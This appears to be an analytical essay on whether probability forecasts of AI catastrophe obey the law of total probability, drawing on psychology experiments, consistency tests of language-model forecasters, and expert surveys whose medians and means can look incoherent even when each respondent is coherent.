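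Tversky and Shafir's vacation problem has the same structure. People imagine that they have just taken an important exam and can book a holiday. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* explains that they are more likely to book if they know the result, whether a pass or a fail, than if they don't. In the original study, 54% booked after a pass and 57% after a fail, but only 32% booked before they knew. Someone who passed has a reason to celebrate and someone who failed has a reason to recover, but someone still waiting has neither reason yet.

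Some psychologists explain these results with the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. In this account, a person who hasn't categorised a face isn't in a definite state about it, and the two routes to an attack can reinforce or weaken each other like waves. If w is the chance of saying "good", and r₁ and r₂ are the chances of attacking after "good" and "bad", the law gains an extra term:

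P(attack) = w × r₁ + (1 − w) × r₂ + 2 × √(w × r₁ × (1 − w) × r₂) × cos θ

For narrow faces, the extra term must be about 10 points, so cos θ must be about a quarter. The term disappears when the person says the category aloud, because doing so puts them in a definite state.

This formula is weak because θ can take any value. With these numbers, it could explain any miss of up to 38 points in either direction. A fair test would estimate θ from one set of data and then use that estimate to predict another set.

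The classical alternative is a Markov model, in which a person is always in one definite state and moves between states with certain probabilities. *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making* argues that such models cannot reproduce violations like these. *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* describes an experiment by Kvam and colleagues that tests the Markov model directly. People watched moving dots for half a second. In some trials they then decided whether the dots were moving left or right, and in others they only pressed a key as instructed. Up to 1.5 seconds later, they rated their confidence. A Markov model predicts that the ratings, pooled over both decisions, will be the same in both kinds of trial, but the ratings differed.

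However, that prediction assumes that only the dots, not the decision itself, affect a person's confidence after the decision. Without this assumption, the results could have an ordinary explanation. Someone who has just called a face "good" may feel that she ought to treat it well. She is then in a different situation from someone who was never asked, and the rules of probability don't require people to behave alike in different situations. I would be wary of calling such results irrational, or attributing them to quantum effects, before ruling out this explanation.

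Choosing to attack a face is also different from stating a probability. But the experiments suggest that working through scenarios may change a forecaster's overall p(doom), so it is better to ask for that figure both before and after the scenarios. A different second answer isn't necessarily wrong, since the forecaster may have thought about slowdowns for the first time.

### Coherence as a sign of accuracy

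Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) distinguish two reasons why coherent people might be more accurate. The first comes from how accuracy is scored. De Finetti showed that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower squared error whatever happens. The second is that people who know a subject tend to give coherent answers, so coherence is a sign of knowledge. Collins and colleagues found support for both, but also found that giving coherent people more weight sometimes makes a combined forecast less accurate, especially when the weights are very unequal.

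Karvetski had proposed a method of this kind with other colleagues in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). Each forecaster answers several logically related questions, and the more incoherent her answers are, the less her forecast counts. The method doesn't require a record of her past forecasts, which makes it attractive for subjects like AI catastrophe, where nobody has one.

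The largest data set comes from the 2008 American presidential election. Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, used nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people. They adjusted the estimates to make them coherent and gave more weight to people who seemed more credible. The resulting forecasts were significantly more accurate than those from the same adjustment without the weights.

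The wording of the question also matters. According to *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, earlier work found advantages in asking for relative judgments, such as how many times likelier one event is than another. The invented forecaster might say that catastrophe is 4.5 times as likely without a slowdown as with one. Given her overall 38% and her 20% chance of a slowdown, the risk must then be 10% with a slowdown and 45% without one. Because these two figures are calculated from her overall estimate, they automatically agree with it and can't be used to test her coherence.

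### Language models in 2024

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to grade AI forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. For *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, they took yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and used language models to write others, some from news articles and some about events up to 2028.

They then built sets of logically related questions. For the checks that combine separate events, a language model scored 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-scoring for each check. One set is about whether the space industry will earn more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and whether the Democrats will win the House of Representatives in 2026. It has four questions: the probability of each event, and the probability of the revenue given a Democratic win and given no such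 win. Another model call rejected sets that didn't have the intended logical form. The forecasting model answered each question separately, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

This four-question set, which Paleka and colleagues call ExpEvidence, tests the law of total probability. It is one of ten checks. Others test whether the probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%, or whether P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(A and B).

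Paleka and colleagues score a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model, as in a Dutch book. Their imaginary market changes its prices as the trader buys and sells, which keeps the profit finite. Suppose a model gives an event 50% and its denial 60%. The trader moves the prices to about 45% and 55%. Her profit on each claim is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new price to the old, using the prices of "yes" if the claim proves true and of "no" if it proves false. Her total profit is about 0.01 whether or not the event happens. They count a guaranteed profit of 0.01 or more as a failure.

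They also use a statistical score that compares the miss with the random error expected from someone who estimated each probability by running 400 simulations. The hypothetical forecaster with risks of 60% and 30%, a weight of 50% and an overall probability of 38% would narrowly pass on this score, but she would fail at 37%. The man who reports 1% when his figures average 5.9% would clearly fail. His miss is smaller in percentage points, but random errors of that size are much rarer near zero.

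OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the total-probability check on 45–47% of the sets when scored by profit and on 63–69% when scored by the statistical measure. On the questions about events up to 2028, a version of GPT-4o failed on 35% of the sets by profit and 50% by the statistical measure. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates are out of date, but other researchers still use the method.

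Paleka and colleagues also compared consistency with accuracy, measured by the Brier score (the average squared error). Averaged over all ten checks, the more consistent models were the more accurate ones, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.85 depending on the questions and the scoring. The individual checks varied widely:

| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Law of total probability, by profit | 0.20 | −0.11 |
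| Law of total probability, by statistical score | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| P(A) × P(B \| A) = P(A and B), by profit | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) × P(B \| A) = P(A and B), by statistical score | 0.87 | 0.69 |

How well a model satisfied the law of total probability was a poor guide to its accuracy in three of the four comparisons. One reason may be that a model can satisfy the law without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model answering 50% to every question would pass. A model can also pass by giving nearly the same probability for space revenue in all three cases, which is probably sensible because the House of Representatives has little effect on that revenue. The product rule is harder to satisfy by accident, because P(A and B) has to be lower than P(A) by the right amount.

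Some of the link between consistency and accuracy may reflect general ability, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores.

### Tests of current models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven current models' probabilities follow the law of total probability. Each puzzle gave the model a few records from which to infer which scenario was true. In one, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from each source's past reports whether that source is careful or careless. The right answers are a 25.8% chance that a certain newspaper is careful, an 11.4% chance that the plant closes if it is, and a 37.4% chance if it isn't, which makes the overall probability of closure 30.7%. Potash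 asked for each of these four probabilities in a separate conversation, then compared the model's direct answer for the overall probability with the weighted average calculated from its other three answers.

He measured the misses in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. The invented forecaster, who gave 38% instead of 45%, misses by 0.29, while the man who gave 1% instead of 5.9% misses by 1.8.

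| Model | Average miss (log-odds) | Equivalent near 50% | Persistent miss (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 2 points | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 3 points | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 4 points | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 5 points | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 6.5 points | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6.5 points | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 9 points | 0.35 |

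The two best models missed by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Each average covers only 90 tests, so small differences between models mean little.

The last column separates noise from inconsistency, much as Costello and Watts do for people. Potash asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the miss remained after allowing for the wording. (This column gives more weight to large misses, so DeepSeek's persistent miss is bigger than its average one.) GLM and Gemini had the same average miss, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging its answers across several wordings would reduce it, while Gemini's persisted. The persistent misses differed in direction, with Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tending to be above their weighted averages and Gemini's below.

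When the synthetic puzzles stated every probability, all seven models were nearly exact. The largest misses came when the evidence was verbal ("most sources are careful") and the claim combined several smaller ones. On those puzzles, Gemini missed by 0.64 on average and Haiku by 0.80, or about 15 and 19 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and wordings that made a model reason for longer didn't make it more coherent.

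Within every model, errors tended to be larger when the direct answer was further from the weighted average (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly inevitable, because if two estimates of the same number disagree, at least one is wrong. But the size of the gap doesn't show which. The weighted average was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39–49% of cases, depending on the model, so a forecaster who fails the check shouldn't automatically replace her overall probability with the weighted average.

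DeepSeek and GLM each made a mistake that resembles the confusion over slowdowns. Potash asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from. DeepSeek answered with a conditional probability of 67%, the share of batteries that kept their capacity among those technicians had *chosen* to charge slowly. The question required a counterfactual probability, which was 60.5%. The two figures differ because technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from one line.

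In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models on stock prices. The models saw 60 days of a stock's returns and estimated the chances that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee per dollar of bets. If the answers are made coherent while keeping the largest adjustment to any answer as small as possible, that adjustment equals this profit. It was 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, but ranking them by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by coherence, with a correlation of 0.91.

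They didn't ask for conditional probabilities, so their results concern coherence in general, but two of them matter for AI forecasts. The models were less coherent when questions linked several days or stocks, and when they were given some added information, such as the company's name and a news headline about it. Irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold. A model might therefore give less consistent figures after reading an alarming story about AI.

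In all these tests, the model answered in separate conversations and couldn't see its earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also tests related probabilities within one conversation, where consistency is easier because the model can see what it has already said. A person's published p(doom) figures are usually more like answers from separate conversations, because the person gave them to different interviewers.

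### Making forecasts coherent

If inconsistent forecasts tend to be less accurate, making them consistent might improve them. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a program that generates related questions and uses the trader's prices as corrected forecasts. The program made GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, though the improvement was smallest for the law of total probability. It didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks.

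This is consistent with de Finetti's result that some coherent figures are certain to have a smaller *total* squared error than the incoherent ones. The total also includes the conditional forecasts and the weights, so it can shrink even when the error in the overall probability grows. The invented forecaster improved her total by moving her overall probability from 38% to 41%, but if there is no catastrophe, that forecast scores worse at 41% than it would have at 38%.

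Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success. They started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searches the news, and used another model to write related questions for each forecast. They then trained a smaller model to read all the answers *and the reasoning behind them*, and to revise the forecasts together. On 1,587 questions, they compared several methods:

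| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% |
| The same, without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Average of ten runs of the original forecaster | −6.6% |
| Nearest coherent set of figures | −2.8% |
| Untrained language model asked to reconcile the figures | +4.0% |

Negative changes are improvements. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent figures removed every inconsistency but achieved less than a third of the improvement. Averaging ten runs achieved over two thirds of it without enforcing consistency, which suggests that much of the original error was noise. The reasoning helps because it can show why two forecasts disagree, for example that one left out a piece of news. Yuan and colleagues enforced only rules about an event and its opposite, complete lists of outcomes, and events that include other events, so their results don't show how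 well the method would work on conditional probabilities.

Training for accuracy can also make a model more coherent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model on forecasting reduced its violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks by 15% on the profit score and 4% on the statistical score. The model did worse on some checks, particularly the one on negations. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalising incoherence itself during training.

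### From ordinary questions to AI catastrophe

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) comes closest to a test on AI catastrophe. Kauk asked 241 models how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. But Kauk asked only for the overall probability, with a range around it, and for the most likely cause if the catastrophe happened, which was loss of control over AI in 88% of answers. The check instead needs the probability of catastrophe given each scenario.

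In Kauk's data, differences between runs of the same model accounted for nearly half the variation in single answers, so anyone who adds the missing questions should average several runs for each figure. Of the explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the 10% is probably not an independent judgment. A model that repeats a published figure for the total but makes its own estimates of the risks with and without a slowdown could fail in the same way as the researcher who deferred to her colleagues only about the total.

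*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of doom into four component probabilities. As of March 2025, its authors knew of no expert estimates of these four.

The results on ordinary questions are only a rough guide to how forecasters would do on questions about AI catastrophe. Those questions resemble Potash's hardest puzzles, which have verbal evidence and several uncertain steps, so misses of 10 or 20 points wouldn't be surprising even from models that are nearly exact on easy puzzles. But Potash left out every puzzle whose true answer was below 10% or above 90%, so we can infer little from his results about someone with a p(doom) of 1%.

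The link between coherence and accuracy is harder to apply to AI catastrophe, because it comes from questions with known answers, on which knowledgeable forecasters can be right for good reasons. If nobody has much relevant knowledge about AI catastrophe, coherent answers may only show that a person is careful with numbers. A forecaster can at least check whether the gap between her overall probability and the one her scenario estimates imply is consistent. To do this, she answers the same questions again a few weeks later, in different words and without looking at her old answers. If the gap changes direction, averaging her answers will reduce it. Otherwise, she has to work out which of her estimates she no longer believes.

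## Can survey medians and group forecasts be checked in the same way?

Surveys and forecasting projects usually publish one median or mean for a group. These figures can fail the range test even when every member's estimates are coherent.

### Three coherent forecasters

Suppose three forecasters consider scenario B, in which a government project is the first to build AGI. The first thinks B is likely and dangerous. The second thinks it is unlikely but would find it reassuring. The third thinks it makes no difference to the risk.

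| | Weight on B | Risk given B | Risk otherwise | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Second | 10% | 10% | 90% | 82% |
| Third | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| Mean | 50% | 37% | 37% | 58% |

Each forecaster passes the weighted-average test (for the first, 90% × 90% + 10% × 10% = 82%). But the median risk is 10% in each scenario, and the median overall probability is 82%. One person who gave those three figures would fail the range test by 72 points.

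The medians disagree because they come from different people. The first two forecasters each fear a different scenario and expect it to happen. Only one of the three forecasters fears each scenario, so their fears don't affect the scenario medians, but two of the three are worried overall, which raises the overall median. Medians can fail the check even if everybody agrees on the weights. If all three gave B 50%, their overall probabilities would be 50%, 50% and 10%, and the median would be 50%.

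The means also fail, since a risk of 37% in both scenarios requires 37% overall. For each scenario,

mean of (weight × risk) = mean weight × mean risk + covariance of weight and risk

The covariance measures whether the people who give a scenario more weight also give it a higher risk. Here they do, and the covariance adds about 10.7 points in each scenario, which together account for the gap between 37% and 58%. If all three people gave B the same weight, the covariance would be zero and the means would pass the check.

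Averaging the joint probabilities before dividing fixes the figures. The three forecasters' probabilities for "B *and* a catastrophe" are 81%, 1% and 5%, with a mean of 29%. Dividing this by the mean weight of 50% gives a risk of 58% given B. The same calculation gives 58% without B, so the group's overall risk is also 58%.

### Linear and geometric pooling

Averaging people's probabilities in this way is called linear pooling. It preserves the law of total probability because each forecaster's P(C) equals P(B and C) + P(not-B and C), and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. We have to calculate the conditional probabilities from the pooled figures, as above. Averaging them directly gives the 37%.

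Geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of people's probabilities and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The prize entry discussed earlier used a geometric mean over possible worlds rather than people. If we pool each question separately, the three forecasters' two risks each become 32% and their overall probability becomes 57%, so the group's forecasts fail the check again.

We could instead pool the four combinations of B or not-B with catastrophe or no catastrophe. The results are coherent, with a risk of 32% in each scenario and overall. But the group's overall probability then depends on which questions the survey asks. It is 57% if the survey asks only about catastrophe and 32% if it also asks about B, even though each person's beliefs are the same. Linear pooling gives 58% in both cases.

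Linear pooling has a different problem. If the forecasters learn that B has happened, their probabilities of catastrophe become 90%, 10% and 10%. If they learn that it hasn't, they become 10%, 90% and 10%. The mean falls from 58% to 37% either way. It would stay at 58% if more weight went to forecasters who had thought the actual outcome more likely. If B happened, for example, the weights would be 60%, 7% and 33%. Geometric pooling of the four combinations avoids this problem, since the group's probability would be 32% before and after.

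A survey's mean risk of 37% given B is therefore a prediction of what the average answer would be if B happened. That is useful, but it is not the conditional probability needed to check an overall figure of 58%.

### Skeptics and worriers

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a project in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Lohn cites the 250-fold disagreement between these two groups. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the participants spent eight weeks looking for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. All but one of the cruxes would be settled by 2030. At the end of the project, the skeptics'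 median probability of catastrophe was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%.

For each of 37 cruxes, participants gave their overall probability of catastrophe, the chance that the answer would be yes, and the risk if the answer was yes. The researchers then calculated the risk if the answer was no. Because this risk is calculated from the other figures, it always agrees with them, and a set can fail only if the calculated risk is impossible. The researchers asked participants to revise any set that implied a negative risk. They dropped six of the 647 sets because these were still incoherent or the participant declined to change them. They also dropped seven in which the calculated risk was exactly 0% or 100%, which they thought were mistakes.

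Six of the 647 sets failed, which is under 1%, but that count leaves out any sets that participants corrected when asked, and the test was much easier for concerned participants to pass than for skeptics. A set fails when the chance given to a crux, multiplied by the risk of catastrophe if the crux occurs, exceeds the overall probability. A concerned participant with an overall probability of 20% can't fail on a crux to which she gives a 20% chance or less, whatever risk she attaches to it. A skeptic with an overall probability of 0.1% who gives a crux a 20% chance fails if she puts the risk above 0.5%.

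The group medians do much worse than the individual sets. The table shows the cruxes with the lowest and highest weighted averages in each group.

| Group | Crux | Median weight | Median risk if yes | Median risk if no | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Taiwan and China | 30% | 22% | 10% | 13.6% |
| Concerned | Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 27.1% |
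| Skeptics | Superforecasters change their minds | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| Skeptics | Progress in lethal technologies | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.30% |

If these were one person's figures, they would be badly incoherent, since every partition has to give the same total. The skeptics' overall median of 0.12% fails the range test on lethal technologies because it is below both 0.19% and 0.75%. Yet each person's own set of figures is coherent. The medians also come from slightly different groups of people, since not everyone answered about every crux.

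Medians can also hide the direction of people's views. All 22 participants answered one crux question, whether world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070. Six of the concerned group's 11 members thought such growth would make a catastrophe less likely, yet the group's median risk was higher with the growth (26%) than without it (about 20%).

Two members of the group explained their reasoning under the pseudonyms Vincent and Stella. Vincent thought explosive growth would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella noted that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so a yes would mean people had learned to control very capable systems.

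| | Chance of growth | Risk given growth | Risk otherwise | Overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 35% | 60% | 13.9% | 30% |
| Stella | 52% | 1% | 19.8% | 10% |
| Plain mean | 43.5% | 30.5% | 16.9% | 20% |
| Joint probabilities averaged first | 43.5% | 24.7% | 16.4% | 20% |

The unweighted means imply an overall probability of 22.8%, nearly 3 points too high. Stella thinks growth is more likely than Vincent does, so her low risk estimate should get more weight in the group's estimate of risk given growth.

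Both treated growth as evidence about the kind of world they would be in, as the check requires. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that participants could have read the questions causally, but they think most did not, based on the written explanations.

### An impossible average

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024), the institute's next report, made a similar problem easier to see. The researchers interviewed 24 people to find events that would signal a higher or lower risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, then surveyed eight skeptical superforecasters and 11 concerned experts about the most promising indicators. The survey software checked each person's answers for coherence and asked for corrections, and the researchers followed up on any that were still incoherent.

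The superforecasters gave a mean probability of 16% to one event, that by 2030 AI systems would be keeping many people from voting, moving freely or using their money. On average, they said it would multiply the risk of extinction by 13.4. Their mean overall probability was 0.25%, so the risk given the event would be about 3.4%. The event would then contribute 16% × 3.4%, or about 0.54%, which is more than twice the overall probability.

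The cause was one superforecaster who gave the event a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. Those figures are coherent, because the event contributes only 0.05 percentage points of the 0.1% overall risk. The other seven gave the event an average chance of 18% and an average multiplier of about 1. The average multiplier for all eight is therefore (100 + 7) / 8, or about 13.4. Using the averages combines one person's hundredfold increase with the others' much higher probability for the event.

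A quick test for figures in this form is that the weight multiplied by the multiplier can't exceed 1, because a scenario can't contribute more than the whole overall probability. Here the product is 2.1. For another event, in which AI systems unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world responds badly, the superforecasters' weight of 6% and multiplier of 23.2 give about 1.4. McCaslin and colleagues used each person's own figures to measure how informative each question was, so these averages don't affect their main results.

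The researchers also asked seven of the superforecasters for a complete partition, which few studies do. Four yes-or-no questions gave 16 combinations, and each person stated a probability for every combination and the risk of extinction in it. The researchers made sure that the probabilities added up to 100%. They then showed the weighted average, which was the overall risk implied by the answers, to each person, who could then correct it.

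To draw a tree for the group, the researchers averaged the 16 weights and the 16 risks separately, which gave an overall risk of 0.94%. They attribute the increase from 0.25% to two people who raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, because of recent events or the exercise itself. But those two increases could raise the seven people's average only to about 0.8%. Averaging the weights and risks separately probably explains some of the remaining difference.

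### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's six steps

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of each of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument. Their median answers in May 2023 were 80% for feasible systems by 2070, 90% for strong incentives, 58% for the difficulty of alignment, 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for permanent disempowerment and 40% for this being an existential catastrophe. These multiply to about 0.2%, but the group's median for all six together was 1%. Carlsmith (2023) notes the difference in a footnote to *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

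Taking medians could by itself create a gap between a group's overall probability and the product of its estimates for each step. Suppose three people estimate a chain of two steps. One says 80% and 10%, another says 10% and 80%, and the third says 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, and these medians multiply to 1%, but the median of the three people's own products is 8%.

The other possibility is that some forecasters gave a direct estimate higher than the product of their steps. Forecasters had to say in the survey whether multiplying the steps gave a significantly different result from estimating the catastrophe directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith doesn't say how they answered or how they arrived at the 1%, but he links to a public spreadsheet of individual forecasts and to many of the written reviews.

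We can't tell from the spreadsheet where the 1% came from, though, because it contains the forecasts that people first made alone. The May 2023 medians came after the superforecasters had discussed the questions as a team and others had joined in. Carlsmith also made a few small adjustments to the spreadsheet. For example, he averaged two sets of answers from a forecaster who had used two definitions, and replaced some entries of "0.01%" with looser answers, such as "less than 0.5%", that better matched the forecaster's review.

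In a second part of the project, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. A single person with these views would have an overall probability of at least 2.4% by 2200. That figure doesn't conflict with the 1%, which is only for catastrophes by 2070.

### When different people answer

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and gave different respondents different versions of its question about extinction. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%. The median was 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely.

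Nobody contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both versions. But this comparison of medians is more informative than the earlier ones. If every person gives the narrower outcome a probability no higher than the broader one, the median for the narrower outcome can't be higher either. The survey assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs. Unless the difference is due to chance, many respondents would probably have been incoherent if they had answered both. The size of the difference is less informative, because researchers tend to answer in round numbers, and a few changed answers can move a median from 5% to 10%.

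Forecasting sites have a similar difficulty. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lists the extinction question from McCaslin and colleagues' study, four of the events they found most informative, and, for each event, a conditional pair on the risk of extinction if it happens and if it doesn't. Readers can get every number they need for the weighted-average test. But forecasters choose which questions to answer and when to update, so the four numbers for an event may come from different people at different times.

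Combining one group's weight with another group's risks can create a violation by itself. Manifold's thinly traded market *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* gave a 66% chance that developers would shut down an AI system because it sought power. McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters gave that event a mean probability of 38% and thought it would multiply the risk of extinction by 2.4. The product of their own figures is about 0.9, which is within the limit of 1. Replacing their 38% with Manifold's 66% raises the product to about 1.6, which is impossible.

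### What a survey has to publish

Readers can run the check only if a survey publishes an anonymised row for each respondent. Each row should contain the overall probability, the weight of every scenario and the risk in each, all for the same outcome and deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes anonymised data and code for its project with the skeptics and the concerned group, so readers can recalculate its results. They still can't find ordinary misses in the data, because participants never gave the risk if the answer was no, and a survey has to ask for that figure.

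A survey should keep people's first answers as well as their revised ones, and record who received a warning about incoherence. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the answers were coherent from the start or became so because of the warnings. The scenarios also have to cover every possible outcome. If a survey offers only slow, moderate and rapid progress, a respondent who expects none of them has nowhere to put her probability.

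Experts in a small field might be recognisable from their answers even without their names. In that case, the researchers can multiply each respondent's scenario weights by the corresponding risks and publish the means of those products, along with the mean weights and the mean overall probability. Readers can then add up the mean products and compare the total with the mean overall probability. They also need to know how many respondents gave inconsistent answers and by how much, because individual errors can cancel out. For example, if two people's scenario figures both give a weighted average of 45%, but their overall probabilities are 38% and 52%, the means match even though each person is off by 7 percentage points.

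A survey that publishes only medians can't be checked in this way, but one that also publishes the spread of answers allows a limited test. Suppose more than three quarters of respondents put the risk at 30% or less with a slowdown, and more than three quarters put it at 30% or less without one. Fewer than a quarter are above 30% on each question, so more than half must be at or below 30% on both. If those respondents are coherent, their overall probabilities are also at most 30%, and so is the median for the whole group. A median overall probability of 40% from the same group would show that some respondents are incoherent, but not which ones.
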